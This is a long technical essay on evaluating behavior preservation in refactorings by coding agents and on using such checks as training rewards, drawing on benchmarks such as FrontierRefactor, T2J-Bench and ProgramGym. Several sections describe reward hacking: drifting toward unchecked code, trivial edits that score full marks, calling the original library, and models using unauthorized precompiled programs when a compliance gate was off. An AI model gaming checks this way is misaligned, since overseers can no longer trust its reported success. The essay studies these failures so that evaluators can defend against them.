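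Meta had more trouble telling bugs from intended differences when it tried similar tests on its own code. In *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta*, Becker, Chen and colleagues (2026) report asking engineers about 41 differences that generated tests had exposed. Only eight were bugs, though four of those would have caused serious failures. In a refactoring task, the evaluator doesn't have to guess whether the developer wanted a difference, because the task calls for none.

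Becker and colleagues also compared two ways of generating tests. In the simpler one, the model treats the new version as a faulty copy of the old and tries to write a test that tells them apart. This produced a test that passed on the old version and failed on the new one for 4.0% of code changes. In the other, the model first lists ways the change could go wrong, plants each mistake in the old code, and writes tests to catch those mistakes. Running these tests on the real change raised the figure to 7.9%. This second approach should suit refactoring, where many of the likely mistakes are predictable, such as a forgotten caller or a lost special case.

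The evaluation of SemaDiff, the Java tool that generates a class to call the changed code in both versions, comes closer to measuring detection because Ayub and colleagues labeled the commits by hand. Excluding failed runs, SemaDiff detected 59% of the behavior changes with GPT-5, 50% with a DeepSeek model, and 20% with Code Llama. It detected 38% when Randoop wrote the tests instead of a model. None of these configurations raised a false alarm. When a refactoring can be rejected only if a test behaves differently on the two versions, a weak search leads mainly to accepting refactorings that changed behavior.

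SemaDiff may miss some changes because its instructions tell the model to be conservative, to return only the tests it is most confident in, and to write only passing tests if the edit looks like a pure refactoring. When the researchers just asked ChatGPT to read the commits and give an opinion, it recognized 87 of the 95 behavior changes, compared with SemaDiff's 53. ChatGPT therefore recognized at least 34 changes that SemaDiff's tests did not expose. An evaluator would probably do better to have the model assume that a difference exists, as in Meta's simpler method, and keep looking for it.

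### Deciding when to stop

The chance that an accepted refactoring is faulty depends on how many were faulty to begin with, as well as on the search. SemaDiff missed 41% of the behavior changes in its completed runs. About half the commits in its dataset had changed behavior, so roughly 30% of those it cleared were faulty. If only 10% of refactorings changed behavior and the tool missed the same share, the figure would be

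(0.10 × 0.41) / (0.10 × 0.41 + 0.90) ≈ 0.04

or about 4%. The same search could therefore be adequate for a careful agent and inadequate for a careless one.

The panel in *SWE Refactor Bench* faced mostly faulty submissions, so even a small miss rate matters. If the six verifiers caught 90% of the faulty submissions, their 60 rejections would imply about 67 faulty ones, and about seven of the 28 accepted submissions would be wrong. Nobody knows the panel's true miss rate. An evaluator can estimate it by planting known behavior changes in sound refactorings, but real changes may be harder to find than planted ones, as with mutants.

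Fuzzers have a more formal stopping rule. *STADS* (2018) treats each new path through a program like a new species in a wildlife survey. The tester counts the paths that exactly one input has taken and divides by the number of inputs so far. This Good-Turing estimate approximates the chance that the next input will take a new path. With 14 such paths after two million inputs, the estimate is 7 in a million. In an example from *STADS*, a fuzzer at that level needed about 1.5 minutes to find another path after 12 hours, and the expected time after 24 hours was 15 minutes. The tester stops when the remaining chance is low enough to accept, though it never reaches zero.

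For refactoring, this rule covers only part of the problem, because two versions can differ on a path that the fuzzer has already taken. In the pay calculation that overflowed, the extreme negative number took the same branches of the original code as any ordinary number below 40. The rule also doesn't apply to agents. A fuzzer's past discoveries help predict its next ones because it keeps generating inputs in much the same way, whereas an agent may try something different after an hour of finding nothing.

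Evaluators who insist on proofs may still depend on a search. Ye, Ghai and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software*, had agents translate 17 applications from languages such as C and Rust into Lean, then make individual functions faster. The agents produced 92 faster functions, each with a proof that, on every input, it gives the same result as the Lean function it replaced. But Ye and colleagues relied on differential testing, strengthened with fuzzing and mutation analysis, to check the translation into Lean. If an agent changed an application's behavior during translation and the tests missed it, the later proofs would not catch the mistake, because they only show that the faster functions match the Lean ones.

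## Which differences count as a change in behavior

When a search finds a difference, the evaluator has to decide whether it matters. A strict comparison rejects a refactoring that only reorders a set of names or makes an error message clearer, though many maintainers would accept either change.

The case for strictness rests on Hyrum's law, an observation by the Google engineer Hyrum Wright. According to the first chapter of Google's book on software engineering, once an API (the functions a program offers to other code) has enough users, "all observable behaviors of your system will be depended on by somebody", whatever the documentation promises. The chapter's example is the order in which a program visits the items of a hash-based set. Most programmers know not to rely on that order, and some languages randomize it to discourage it. But some code uses the randomized order as a crude random-number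 generator and would break if the order became fixed.

Others count a difference as a change in behavior only if it breaks a declared contract. The compatibility promise of the programming language Go, *Go 1 and the Future of Go Programs*, covers programs that follow the language's specification, with exceptions that include unspecified behavior, bugs and performance. Maintainers have good reason to want such exceptions. Kennelly (2025), in *Performance Tip of the Week #93*, describes changes to observable but unspecified behavior as a potentially large source of performance improvements.

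Go's developers preserve more behavior than their contract requires. According to The Go Blog's *Backward Compatibility, Go 1.21, and Go 2*, they test each upcoming version on all of Google's internal Go code, and usually undo or rewrite a change that breaks something. But they kept a sorting algorithm that was about 10% faster even though it put equal items in a different order. Cox (2022) later proposed that older programs keep their old behavior, including old sort orders, even when developers build them with a newer version of Go.

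Go's developers broke some programs to gain speed or improve a feature. A refactoring gives users no benefit to offset such breakage, so an evaluator should probably start by counting every observable difference as a change in behavior, and make exceptions only where that rule would reject sound restructuring.

### Errors, order and logs

Both versions should fail on the same inputs with the same type of error, because callers often use the type to decide how to recover. It is harder to decide whether a changed error message counts, because some callers check the text. In Go's web library, the error for an oversized request has the text `http: request body too large`. According to a comment in the source code, quoted in the blog post *Software Engineering*, this text can't change because of Hyrum's law. For years callers could recognize this error only by its text, and users on Go's issue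 tracker asked for a proper error type.

Before comparing messages, an evaluator should remove line numbers, file paths and memory addresses, which change whenever code moves. Removing every number would hide changes in behavior, such as a limit that went from 10 to 100.

*Regression Testing with a Natural Language Oracle* (Pradel, 2025) describes a looser rule. Its tool, Testora, discards any test that makes both versions raise an error, since the test has probably misused the code. This rule misses a refactoring that turns a `KeyError` into a `ValueError`, which will crash a caller that catches only `KeyError`.

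When results are unordered collections, the evaluator can sort both before comparing them. This is safe only if the original code returns an unordered type, such as a Python set, or returns results whose order already varies between runs. If the evaluator sorts every list, it will not notice when an agent deletes the line that sorts search results. Even with a set, sorting may hide a change that matters, for example when a library copies the set into a network response and the recipient relies on the order.

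A comparison of logs should ignore timestamps, process numbers and the name of the function that wrote each line. The wording matters if another program reads it. If an alarm counts lines that contain `payment failed` and an agent changes the text to `payment declined`, every return value stays the same but the alarm stops going off. Comparing warnings and errors exactly while ignoring debugging messages is a workable compromise, although it misses changes that affect tools that read those messages.

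### Rounding, randomness and time

In Python, `(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3` gives 0.6000000000000001, while `0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3)` gives 0.6. An agent that merges two loops can easily change the order of additions, so an exact comparison would reject many sound refactorings of numerical code. The usual remedy is to allow a tolerance, such as one part in a billion, but this can hide a difference that matters to a caller, for instance one that checks whether the total is greater than 0.6.

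Pradel's paper describes two changes to the scientific library SciPy that altered numerical results by very different amounts. One was meant to make a function more precise, and changed its result from 3.4076059644443806 to 3.40760596444438. The other was meant only to support more kinds of array, but changed an entropy estimate from 2.3588 to 2.5285, an error of about 7%. With a tolerance of one part in a billion, a comparison of old and new results would accept the first change, which is harmless, and catch the bug in the second.

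Random output can match exactly if both versions start from the same seed. *NEP 19* (Kern, 2018) explains that the numerical library NumPy once promised the same numbers from the same seed in all future versions, except where the old numbers were wrong. The promise blocked faster algorithms, and many of the contributors who had offered them gave up. It was also not always kept, because results could differ between machines. NumPy's *Compatibility policy* now guarantees the same numbers only when the seed, calls, build, environment and machine are all the same.

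An evaluator can meet all those conditions by running both versions in identical containers on one machine. If the task allows the refactored code to draw random numbers in a different order, the evaluator has to compare averages or other statistics over many seeds. This comparison may miss a rare wrong result.

A fixed clock solves most problems with time, but it should not be set to a round time. When Go switched from reporting time in microseconds to nanoseconds, it broke tests that saved a time and expected to load the same one back, because the storage format kept only microseconds. A fake clock set to exactly noon would have hidden the problem, because the digits lost in storage would all have been zero.

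### Names, helpers and accidental bug fixes

If a task asks for a new public name, the comparison must accept that name and reject any other change to the interface. Go's developers keep a file listing everything their packages offer to other code, and a test fails if the code no longer matches. An evaluator can make such a list for both versions and allow only the differences that the task requests. SWE Atlas specifies these in its interface specifications. The list doesn't show what the functions do. Even an addition can break callers. When Go 1.1 added a third field to a structure for network addresses, programs that filled in the two old fields by position stopped compiling.

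An agent should be free to remove private helpers. Testora discards tests that call a Python function whose name starts with an underscore, the usual sign that outside code shouldn't use it. But the sign isn't always reliable. NumPy had to keep an object called `_rand` through a redesign because Kern had promised the developers of another library, scikit-learn, that the name would be stable. The task's author can search other projects for uses of supposedly private names before the task starts.

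Agents may also fix bugs while refactoring. Of the 30 pull requests in which Testora found an unintended change, 19 introduced a bug and 11 fixed one. A refactoring check should normally reject the fixes too, because callers may have adapted to the old behavior. For example, one program tried Go's number parser first and ran its own code for numbers with underscores only if the parser failed. When the parser began to accept underscores, that code stopped running.

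When NumPy's developers redesigned its random-number generation, they kept the old class, and their policy was to add warnings about its bugs instead of fixing them. An agent can likewise report a bug without fixing it. But a strict check also rejects fixes to security holes, so the task should name any known holes as exceptions.

### Speed and memory

Traini, Di Pompeo and colleagues (2022), in *How Software Refactoring Impacts Execution Time*, measured how 167 refactorings from 82 commits in 20 Java systems affected execution time, using the projects' own benchmarks. They checked by hand that only refactoring had changed the code each benchmark ran, then ran the benchmarks before and after each commit, restarting Java ten times for each version. They counted a benchmark as slower if the 95% confidence interval for the change was entirely above zero.

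Each of the seven types of refactoring with enough data to analyze separately slowed some benchmarks. Extracting a class slowed 16% of the affected benchmarks, and extracting a method slowed 12%. A new class can make the program create more objects, so Java has to pause more often to reclaim memory. Extracting a method can also make code faster, because Java's runtime compiler is more likely to copy a short method into its caller.

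More than 40% of the commits slowed at least one benchmark, but chance could explain much of that figure. An average of 22 benchmarks ran per commit, and an unchanged benchmark has about a 2.5% chance of appearing slower. With 22 independent benchmarks, a commit with no real effect would still appear to slow at least one of them 43% of the time. About 10% of all benchmarks slowed, which is better evidence of real slowdowns because chance alone would produce about a quarter of that. Half of the slowdowns were between 2% and 6%.

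Developers can miss slowdowns even when they look for them. In the networking library netty, a refactoring slowed two benchmarks by up to 5%, and the developer revised it until the slowdown disappeared. Traini and colleagues ran other benchmarks on the merged version and found slowdowns of up to three times.

Running times vary too much between runs for an exact comparison, so the evaluator has to set a limit, such as 20% over the original's time on repeated runs. Slowdowns below the limit will pass, and may add up over many refactorings. The inputs should include some large ones, because a refactoring that loads a whole file instead of reading it line by line will pass on a short test file but may run out of memory on a long one.

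### Graded similarity in T2J-Bench

Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) had to settle many of these questions for numerical code when they built *T2J-BENCH*. In each of its 63 tasks, an agent migrates a repository from PyTorch to JAX, two machine learning frameworks. In 45 tasks the code trains a model, and in 18 it runs a trained model to answer requests. The agent has to restructure the code thoroughly, because PyTorch objects modify their own stored data, while JAX functions take the data as input and return a new version.

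The researchers ran each original on fixed inputs and recorded its results, including model outputs and training losses (measures of a model's error). They also wrote a JAX solution for each task but graded it like any other submission so that its quirks would not become part of the standard.

The two frameworks add numbers in different orders, which rules out exact equality. Feng and colleagues also reject fixed tolerances as arbitrary, and give each comparison a score between 0 and 1. For two single numbers *a* and *b*, leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the score is

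1 − 2|*a* − *b*| / (|*a*| + |*b*|)

Other formulas compare arrays and probability distributions. In single-pass comparisons, a correct migration scores about 0.999. The total reward is

*R* = *s* × (0.5 × *n* + 0.5 × *b*)

where *s* is the share of structural checks passed, *n* is the average similarity on single calculations, and *b* is the average similarity on longer runs, such as training a model.

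An agent could fake a perfect match by having its JAX code call PyTorch. The grader therefore runs without PyTorch or a network connection, and a submission that depends on PyTorch gets no credit. Speed is also part of the required behavior, and a run that takes more than about twice as long as the original scores 0 on the affected checks. A trained model's final loss varies between runs, so the researchers reran the original and gave full marks to any result within the original's range of variation. The same method would work for almost any output that varies.

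Feng and colleagues tested 20 combinations of model and agent software. The best, OpenCode with Claude Opus 5, had an average reward of 0.676, compared with 0.980 for the researchers' own solutions. The reward averages degrees of similarity, so 0.676 doesn't mean that two-thirds of the migrations were correct. OpenCode scored 0.927 on structure but only 0.670 on single calculations, which means that many submissions had the right structure but computed different numbers.

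Agents did better when they had help comparing their code with the original. TwinHarness, a system from the same paper, has one agent role diagnose differences, another edit the code, and a third verify the result by running it. The agents can run the original code but can't see the recorded results or the grader. Comparing the two versions' output can expose a function that used to return a structured object and now returns only the array inside it. A test that unwraps both outputs before comparing them would find them equal, but callers that expect the object would fail.

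TwinHarness raised the reward for Claude Code with Opus 5 from 0.649 to 0.723 over two rounds of work. An ordinary second round raised it only to 0.658, so little of the gain came from extra time. With OpenCode, an ordinary second round made 22 of the 63 migrations worse, compared with two under TwinHarness.

Graded similarity is too lenient for most refactorings. The formula for single numbers gives SciPy's faulty entropy estimate a score of 0.93 out of 1. That score may help an agent halfway through a difficult migration, but the function still returns a wrong answer. When both versions use the same framework, rounding differences are usually tiny, so a pass-or-fail check with a tight tolerance makes more sense.

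### Writing the contract before any agent runs

The task author can put these decisions in a short document before the first rollout. For the JMeter class, it might look like this:

```
Callers:       any code that uses the public methods
Return values: exact; null and "" are different
Errors:        same type and text, ignoring line numbers
Logs:          warnings and errors exact, debugging ignored
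Renames:       none
Speed:         at most 20% slower on the stated benchmark
Memory:        at most 20% more on the largest test plan
Bug fixes:     none; report bugs without fixing them
```

Three trial runs can then test the contract. Running the original twice and comparing the results shows which outputs vary and need a rule. Comparing the original with a refactoring known to be sound, such as a human developer's, shows which rules are too strict. Planting deliberate changes shows whether the normalization hides real changes. Feng and colleagues planted bugs for the tasks that run trained models, and 84% of the checks failed on at least one of them. They also list what their reward doesn't cover, such as the exact words a model generates, because rounding can change which of two equally likely words is chosen.

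Leaving these decisions until a difference turns up is risky, partly because language models often misjudge what a developer intended. Testora uses a model to compare each difference with the description of the change. Its classifier was right about 58% of the differences it labeled unintended, and it identified 60% of all the unintended differences.

*Behavioral Regression Detection for Pull Requests via Structured Oracles* (Fu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes ORION, a tool that first has a model write a contract for each changed function, listing what should change and what should stay the same. One contract, for a video downloader, required that posts with working videos still download, and a test of that requirement exposed a bug. But ORION's best F1 score, which combines false alarms and misses into one number, was only 0.61 out of 1 on 154 pull requests, half of which had regressions.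 Flagging every pull request would have scored 0.67. Some of ORION's errors may come from tests that never exposed the regression, so the score doesn't measure only how well it judges which differences are regressions.

Even in a refactoring, where few or no changes are intended, a person has to decide whether to preserve undocumented behavior, such as the order of a list that has always come back alphabetical by accident. Preserving the order is safer in a published library, but the author of an internal program can search every caller and drop the requirement if none relies on the order.

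## How each check works as a training reward

A check that is good enough for reviewing one finished refactoring can fail as a training reward. Training uses the check to score thousands of rollouts and makes the agent more likely to repeat whatever scored well, so the agent can drift toward behavior changes that the check doesn't detect.

### How training can raise the share of hidden faults

Based on the counts in *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings*, 202 of the 2,807 refactorings that passed the existing tests had changed behavior (7.2%), assuming that every refactoring that preserved behavior passed. The study did not train any models, so this rate is a starting point for refactorings that nobody had optimized against the tests.

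A simple model shows how training could raise that figure. Suppose every refactoring has a 26.4% chance of changing behavior, the overall rate in the study, and the tests catch every fault in the code they check and none elsewhere. Given the study's numbers, 21.7% of the refactorings would then have been in unchecked code.

In this model, an edit to checked code earns the reward 73.6% of the time, and an edit to unchecked code always earns it. Training favors whatever earns more, so the agent moves toward unchecked code:

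| Share of edits in unchecked code | Average reward | Share of accepted refactorings that changed behavior |
|---|---|---|
| 21.7% | 0.79 | 7.2% |
| 50% | 0.87 | 15.2% |
| 100% | 1.00 | 26.4% |

The average reward rises even though the agent makes as many faulty edits as before, so the training curve looks like progress. The shift toward unchecked code could be quick. If each round of training made each kind of edit more likely in proportion to its average reward, about half the edits would be in unchecked code after four rounds.

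A real agent would also learn from its rejected edits to refactor more carefully, and that care might carry over to unchecked code. A task that names the code to refactor leaves the agent less choice about where to edit. The table therefore illustrates a risk and doesn't predict how far a real agent would drift.

The same pressure applies to checks other than tests. *DIFUZZI* (Dristi and Dwyer, 2026) describes a fuzzing tool that compares return values and printed output but does not yet compare changes to files or shared data. An agent trained against it would lose no reward for deleting a line that writes a file.

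### Correct refactorings that fail by chance

An evaluator can shrink the unchecked area by adding checks, but every added check can also fail for no good reason. Suppose a task has 6,000 checks, and each fails at random once in 100,000 runs. The probability that a correct refactoring passes them all is

(1 − 0.00001)⁶⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.942

so 5.8% of correct refactorings fail. A suite of 6,000 is realistic, since *SWE Refactor Bench* averages about 6,500 tests per task. Its migration from Vue to React has 21,769 tests, and at the same failure rate about 20% of correct submissions would fail. The calculation assumes that the failures are independent. If an overloaded machine makes many checks fail in the same run, fewer refactorings are affected.

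Evaluators often run each check five times on the original code and drop any check whose result varies. This has a 41% chance of catching a check that fails once in ten runs, but a 0.005% chance of catching one that fails once in 100,000 runs.

Rerunning failed checks works much better. If the evaluator rejects a refactoring only when the same check fails twice in a row, the chance of a random rejection drops below one in a million. But reruns can miss real faults that are intermittent. If an agent introduces a conflict between two threads that makes a check fail half the time, a rerun will often pass. The evaluator can distinguish these faults from random failures by running the check many times on both the original and refactored code.

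Random rejections affect all correct refactorings equally, so on average they don't teach the agent to prefer one kind over another, but they do add noise. Many training methods compare several rollouts of the same task and reinforce those that scored above the group's average. If all eight rollouts in a group are correct, there is a 38% chance that at least one is rejected at random, and training then discourages a correct rollout.

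Systematic rejections do more harm. A test that calls a private helper by name, for example, teaches the agent to leave that helper alone.

### Multiplying behavior by evidence of refactoring

An unchanged submission passes every behavioral check, so the reward also needs evidence that the agent did the refactoring. Liang and colleagues call it essential to combine the two. The way the evaluator combines their scores also matters a lot.

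Let *B* be 1 if the behavioral check passes and 0 if it fails, and let *S* be the share of the requested restructuring that the agent completed. If the reward is the average of *B* and *S*, an unchanged submission and a complete restructuring that breaks the program both earn 0.5.

With detailed instructions on CodeTaste, Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed the tests 43% of the time and satisfied 67% of the structural rules. If the reward averaged these two scores, it would have earned 0.55 for its attempts and 0.5 for doing nothing. Under the product *B* × *S*, doing nothing and breaking the program both earn 0. CodeTaste's own score works like this product, and T2J-BENCH also multiplies by the share of structural checks passed.

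*S* has to measure the restructuring the task requested, because if any edit counts as evidence, the agent can earn the reward with a trivial edit.

### FrontierRefactor's three gates

*FrontierRefactor* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, October 2026) presents a benchmark that combines several of these ideas. In each of its 60 tasks, an agent has to make working code faster without changing its behavior. Half the tasks are done in place, in the same language, and the other half require a rewrite from Python, JavaScript or TypeScript into Rust or Go. The code ranges from 18 to 48,000 lines.

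The researchers started with 184 candidate tasks. They dropped 78 because the code in question took less than half the running time, so speeding it up would have made little difference. They also dropped 31 whose results varied over five repeated runs and 15 whose timings were too noisy.

Each submission then goes through three gates in a fixed order:

- **Compliance.** The submission must not use unapproved libraries, inspect the timer, save results between timed runs or tamper with the original.
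- **Function.** The submission must match the original on every one of a frozen set of hidden tests, called probes. The probes cover return values, errors, printed output and exit codes. The median task has 57 of them.
- **Performance.** The submission must be faster on every timed workload by more than the measurement noise. To estimate the noise, the researchers timed the original against itself 50 times. The typical threshold is a 7% speedup.

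A submission succeeds only if it passes all three gates. Wang and colleagues also define a graded score, which they recommend for training:

| Outcome | Score |
|---|---|
| Breaks a compliance rule or leaves the code unchanged | 0 |
| Complies but fails at least one probe | 0.5 × share of probes passed |
| Passes every probe | 0.5 + 0.5 × speedup, with the speedup capped at 2 |

Six combinations of model and agent software attempted every task three times, for 1,080 runs. Of these, 774 passed every probe, so a check on behavior alone would have given them all the full reward. Only 329 of the 774 were measurably faster than the original code, and 208 were slower, including one in which a C++ image parser took about 30 times as long.

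In-place submissions passed every probe 86.5% of the time, compared with 57.0% for rewrites in another language. Unlike *SWE Refactor Bench*, this evaluation did not search for counterexamples after the probes, so some of the in-place submissions that passed may have changed behavior. The in-place pass rate was higher for whole repositories (95.4%) than for the smallest pieces of code (79.6%), perhaps because agents find safer edits in a large program or because the probes test a smaller share of it.

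Training on in-place tasks with the graded score could teach an agent to make trivial edits. For these tasks, any change to the program's syntax tree, apart from comments and spacing, counts as a modification. An agent that adds one unused variable would therefore pass every probe at the original speed and score about 1.0, while the six systems in the study averaged between 0.71 and 0.86 across all tasks. Capping the score at 0.5 unless the speedup exceeds the noise threshold would reduce the incentive to make such edits. A stricter version would give no credit to submissions without that speedup.

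For refactorings meant to improve readability, the reward would have to use a structural score instead of the speedup. If cosmetic changes raised that score, the reward would have the same weakness.

### Building tasks from a reference program

Training needs far more than 60 tasks, and people can't write tests for all of them. Researchers have instead used existing programs as the source of correct answers.

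*R2E* (Jain, Shetty and colleagues, 2024) did this for single Python functions. GPT-4 Turbo wrote a test harness for each function, with inputs and any necessary setup, such as temporary files. Each time the harness ran, it compared the new code's results with those of a saved copy of the original function, so the model had to write only inputs, not expected outputs. For functions that depend only on their own file, 52% of the harnesses worked, compared with 35% when the model also had to predict the outputs.

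A harness counted as working if it passed when comparing the original function with itself. Across all functions, about 44% of harnesses worked, and these ran about 83% of the branches in the functions they tested. A quarter of the errors in the other harnesses came from the comparison, where a simple equality test is often too crude.

*R2E* (Jain et al.) kept 246 of 9,825 candidate functions for a benchmark in which models write a function from its description. It removed functions with peculiar corner cases because a short description can't specify those cases. A refactoring benchmark should keep such functions, because the agent can read the original code and corner cases are easy to break. *R2E* named refactoring as a possible use of its harnesses but did not train a model.

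In *ProgramGym*, Yang, Bao and colleagues (2026) built 1,648 training tasks from whole programs, starting from 30,459 open-source repositories in C, C++, Go and Rust. In each task, the agent can run a reference program and read its documentation but can't see its source code, and has to write a program that behaves the same.

Agents wrote the tests, and the system kept only those that passed on the reference program, gave the same result on a second run, failed on a dummy program that produces no meaningful output, and contained no weak assertions. One rule for weak assertions excludes tests that check only whether the program exits without an error. The dummy program works as a very crude mutant that exposes tests that pass regardless of what the program does, but not tests that miss a subtle fault.

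The finished tasks have an average of 404 tests each, which run 73% of the reference program's code. Yang and colleagues used about 83 million tokens to build each task, mostly to write tests. The average attempt in *FrontierRefactor* used between 1.6 and 20.7 million tokens, depending on the system, so building one task takes about as many tokens as 4 to 54 attempts. That is modest if an agent will attempt the task hundreds of times.

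These tests could also score refactorings. They run the finished program from outside, so they would keep working after the agent renamed or merged anything inside it. They would not catch breaking changes to a library's interface, and an agent could still break the remaining 27% of the code unnoticed.

### All-or-nothing or partial credit

A reward that requires every test to pass can provide no training signal when success is rare. If each rollout has a 10% chance of success, all eight rollouts in a group will fail 43% of the time, and a method that compares rollouts within the group gets no information. *BoostAPR* (2026), which trains models to fix bugs, therefore gives partial credit for the share of tests passed. It also subtracts a penalty for large edits. The penalty makes sense for bug fixes, but in refactoring it would discourage the large restructurings that a task may request.

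The objection to partial credit is that a high pass rate can hide a serious fault. In one *FrontierRefactor* task, an agent sped up a Python package for network addresses and passed 1,564 of 1,567 assertions, or 99.8%. The three it failed covered rare rules for subnet masks. That pass rate might be progress in bug fixing, but the original code here already passed every assertion, so the three failures are regressions.

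*FrontierRefactor* limits this problem by keeping partial credit below 0.5, so a submission that fails a probe never outscores one that passes them all. But a submission that breaks half the probes still earns 0.25, more than the 0 for unchanged code. That may encourage the agent to try something early in training, but nobody should accept such a submission. Wang and colleagues use only the all-or-nothing result to certify success.

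*ProgramGym* offers some evidence from a training run. The researchers collected attempts by DeepSeek-V4-Flash, filtered them by the share of tests passed, and trained a smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, to imitate the remaining attempts. They tested the trained model on ProgramBench, a set of 200 programs to reproduce.

| Result on ProgramBench | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of tests passed | 34.9% | 42.8% |
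| Programs passing at least 50% of tests | 40.5% | 43.5% |
| Programs passing at least 75% of tests | 18.0% | 9.5% |
| Programs passing at least 95% of tests | 3.5% | 1.5% |

The average improved but the number of nearly correct programs fell, so an evaluator who looked only at the average would have missed the decline. The count in the last row fell only from seven programs to three, but the count in the row above it fell from 36 to 19. The researchers did not compare this filter with a stricter one, so partial credit may not be the cause. Imitating another model's habits could also have hurt.

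Refactoring can avoid the dispute because an agent can usually complete part of a refactoring and leave the program working, whereas a program with a half-fixed bug still has the bug. The evaluator can therefore require every behavioral check to pass and give partial credit for structural improvements. For example, an agent that can't yet merge ten duplicate functions safely can merge two and earn a fifth of the reward.

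### What to hide from the agent

The agent has to see the original code, so it may as well run that code and compare its own version against it. The evaluator should hide the inputs and expected results that decide the score. *FrontierRefactor* gives agents the code and a description of the interface to preserve, but keeps the probes and timed workloads outside their environment.

Feedback during a rollout can reveal the hidden tests indirectly. In *R2E*, Jain and colleagues gave GPT-4 the harness's error messages for functions it had got wrong, and after five rounds it had repaired 33% of those functions. The same harness produced the feedback and the final result, so some repairs may have passed the tests without being fully correct. Wang and colleagues gave agents feedback on speed from one set of workloads and scored them on another.

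Agents can also exploit the environment where the code runs. With the compliance gate turned off, Claude Opus 5's apparent success rate on *FrontierRefactor* rose from 34.4% to 67.9%, because the model used unauthorized precompiled programs for the heavy computation. GPT-6 Astra's rose from 30.6% to 64.8%. None of the 1,080 main submissions broke the rules, so these figures presumably come from separate runs.

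In a refactoring task, the corresponding trick is to keep a copy of the original code and have the new functions call it, which would pass every comparison of behavior. The evaluator should run the refactored version in an environment without the original, and the structural check should look for leftover copies.

Hiding the tests doesn't stop an agent from becoming careless with code they don't check. Over thousands of rollouts, it can learn from the rewards alone that careless edits to error handling go unpunished. Testing each rollout on new inputs helps with part of this problem. DIFUZZI has a language model write an input generator once for each original program and reuses it for every candidate, so an evaluator could use the generator to draw new inputs for each rollout. The same submission might then get different scores on different days, so the evaluator should save the inputs to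 make each result repeatable.

### Training results so far

No published study appears to have trained the same agent on the same refactoring tasks with different behavioral checks as the reward and compared the results. *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings* lists training for both equivalence and code quality as future work. The claim that training with a stronger check produces a more careful agent is therefore plausible but untested.

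The closest result comes from an experiment described in *Synthesizing Executable Specifications to Improve AI Programming Agents* (Jain, 2026). A language model rewrote programs to make them cleaner, and the researchers kept only the rewrites that passed the original tests. Training on 15% of the cleaned programs worked as well as training on the full dataset. The check on preserved behavior produced useful training data, but the trained model learned to solve programming problems, not to refactor.

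Jain also reports two later results for bug fixing. A model trained to imitate successful attempts in R2E-Gym, a set of automatically built tasks, solved 34.4% of SWE-bench Verified, 13.8 points more than one trained on an earlier set of tasks. DeepSWE, trained by reinforcement learning with the test suite as its only reward, solved 42.2%. Both scores are well below those of current agents. Tests can therefore work as a reward when some of them fail at the start, but in refactoring they usually all pass before the agent changes anything.

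Researchers could settle the question by training copies of one model on the same tasks, varying only the behavioral check. They would then search each copy's new refactorings for counterexamples, using a method that none of the copies had trained against. They would also have to measure how much each copy restructured the code, since an agent that barely edits anything will rarely change behavior.

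### The five checks compared

A check requires some work once per task and some work for every rollout, which is a single attempt at the task by an agent. The work per rollout matters more in training, because agents attempt each task many times.

| Check | What it misses | Why it rejects sound refactorings | Cost per task | Cost per rollout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing tests | Code no test runs, results no test checks, inputs no test tries | Tests depend on private names or fail at random | Almost none | One run of the suite, often minutes |
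| Differential testing | Rare inputs, effects the comparison ignores | Impossible inputs, uncontrolled time or randomness | An input generator, plus substitutes for outside services | Both versions run on every input |
| Characterization tests | Behavior nobody recorded, including in branches the agent adds | Recordings include noise or accidental details | Writing and filtering the recordings | One run of the refactored version |
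| Mutation analysis | Faults unlike its mutants, and the refactoring itself, since it only measures tests | Only indirectly, if someone adds overly narrow tests to kill mutants | Up to hours of test runs | None, if the evaluator mutates only the original |
| Equivalence checking | Anything that breaks the proof's assumptions | The prover can't finish or can't model the code | Descriptions of libraries, permitted inputs and side effects | A new proof attempt, which may give no answer |

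Characterization tests are probably the most practical basis for a reward, because most of the work they require happens before training starts. Differential testing is a natural addition for code that is easy to call. By default, DIFUZZI stops after 1,000 inputs or 60 seconds, whichever comes first, and it can also stop at the first difference. In tests on short programs, it detected every mutant that changed behavior and 92% of the behavior changes in independently written solutions. Those programs ran without a database or the rest of a repository, so an evaluator should expect it to need more computation and miss more changes in real projects.

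Mutation analysis is most useful before training, when the evaluator can use low mutation scores to exclude tasks whose tests are too weak. Equivalence checking works as an optional extra check for plain calculations. If the evaluator required a proof for every refactoring, agents would learn to write code that the prover can handle, which may not be easier for people to read.

### Cheap checks for every rollout and audits for a sample

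An evaluator can run fast checks on every rollout and reserve slow or expensive searches for a sample of those that pass. The verifiers in *SWE Refactor Bench* could take up to six agent-hours to check one submission, far too long for every rollout. DiffTestGen took about 16 minutes and cost 4 cents per pull request. That is much less than the $0.50 to $18.57 that an average attempt cost in *FrontierRefactor*, so the evaluator could afford to run DiffTestGen on many more rollouts.

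Auditing a random sample of accepted rollouts can show whether the agent is drifting. Suppose the evaluator audits 200 at regular intervals and detects 80% of behavior changes. If 7.2% of accepted rollouts are faulty, the audit will find about 12. If the share has risen to 15.2%, as in the second row of the first table, it will find about 24. That difference is usually large enough to notice, even though the average reward went up.

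Audits are less effective as a direct deterrent. If the evaluator audits 5% of accepted rollouts and detects 80% of the faults among them, a faulty rollout has only a 4% chance of being caught. To make a hidden fault worth no more than an ordinary rejection, which earns 0, the penalty would have to be 24 times the normal reward:

0.96 × 1 − 0.04 × 24 = 0

Such rare and heavy penalties would make training erratic, and a single mistaken audit would severely punish a correct refactoring.

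A better use of an audit is to turn each counterexample into a permanent test. Every later rollout of that task has to pass the test, so one compute-intensive search improves thousands of quick checks. Before adding a test, the evaluator should run it repeatedly on the original version and confirm that it doesn't depend on a detail the task allows the agent to change. Adding tests also makes the reward stricter over time, so a drop in the average reward may not mean that the agent got worse. Rescoring a saved set of old rollouts with the new tests would show how much of the drop comes from the tests.

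The evaluator should audit a larger share of the refactorings whose changed lines never ran under the quick checks, because training would otherwise favor those edits. A smaller random sample can be kept to estimate the overall share of faulty refactorings.

Some audits should also cover rejected rollouts. If a person or a stronger model finds that many of them preserved behavior, the evaluator can fix the narrow or unstable checks that rejected them before the agent learns to avoid sound refactorings.
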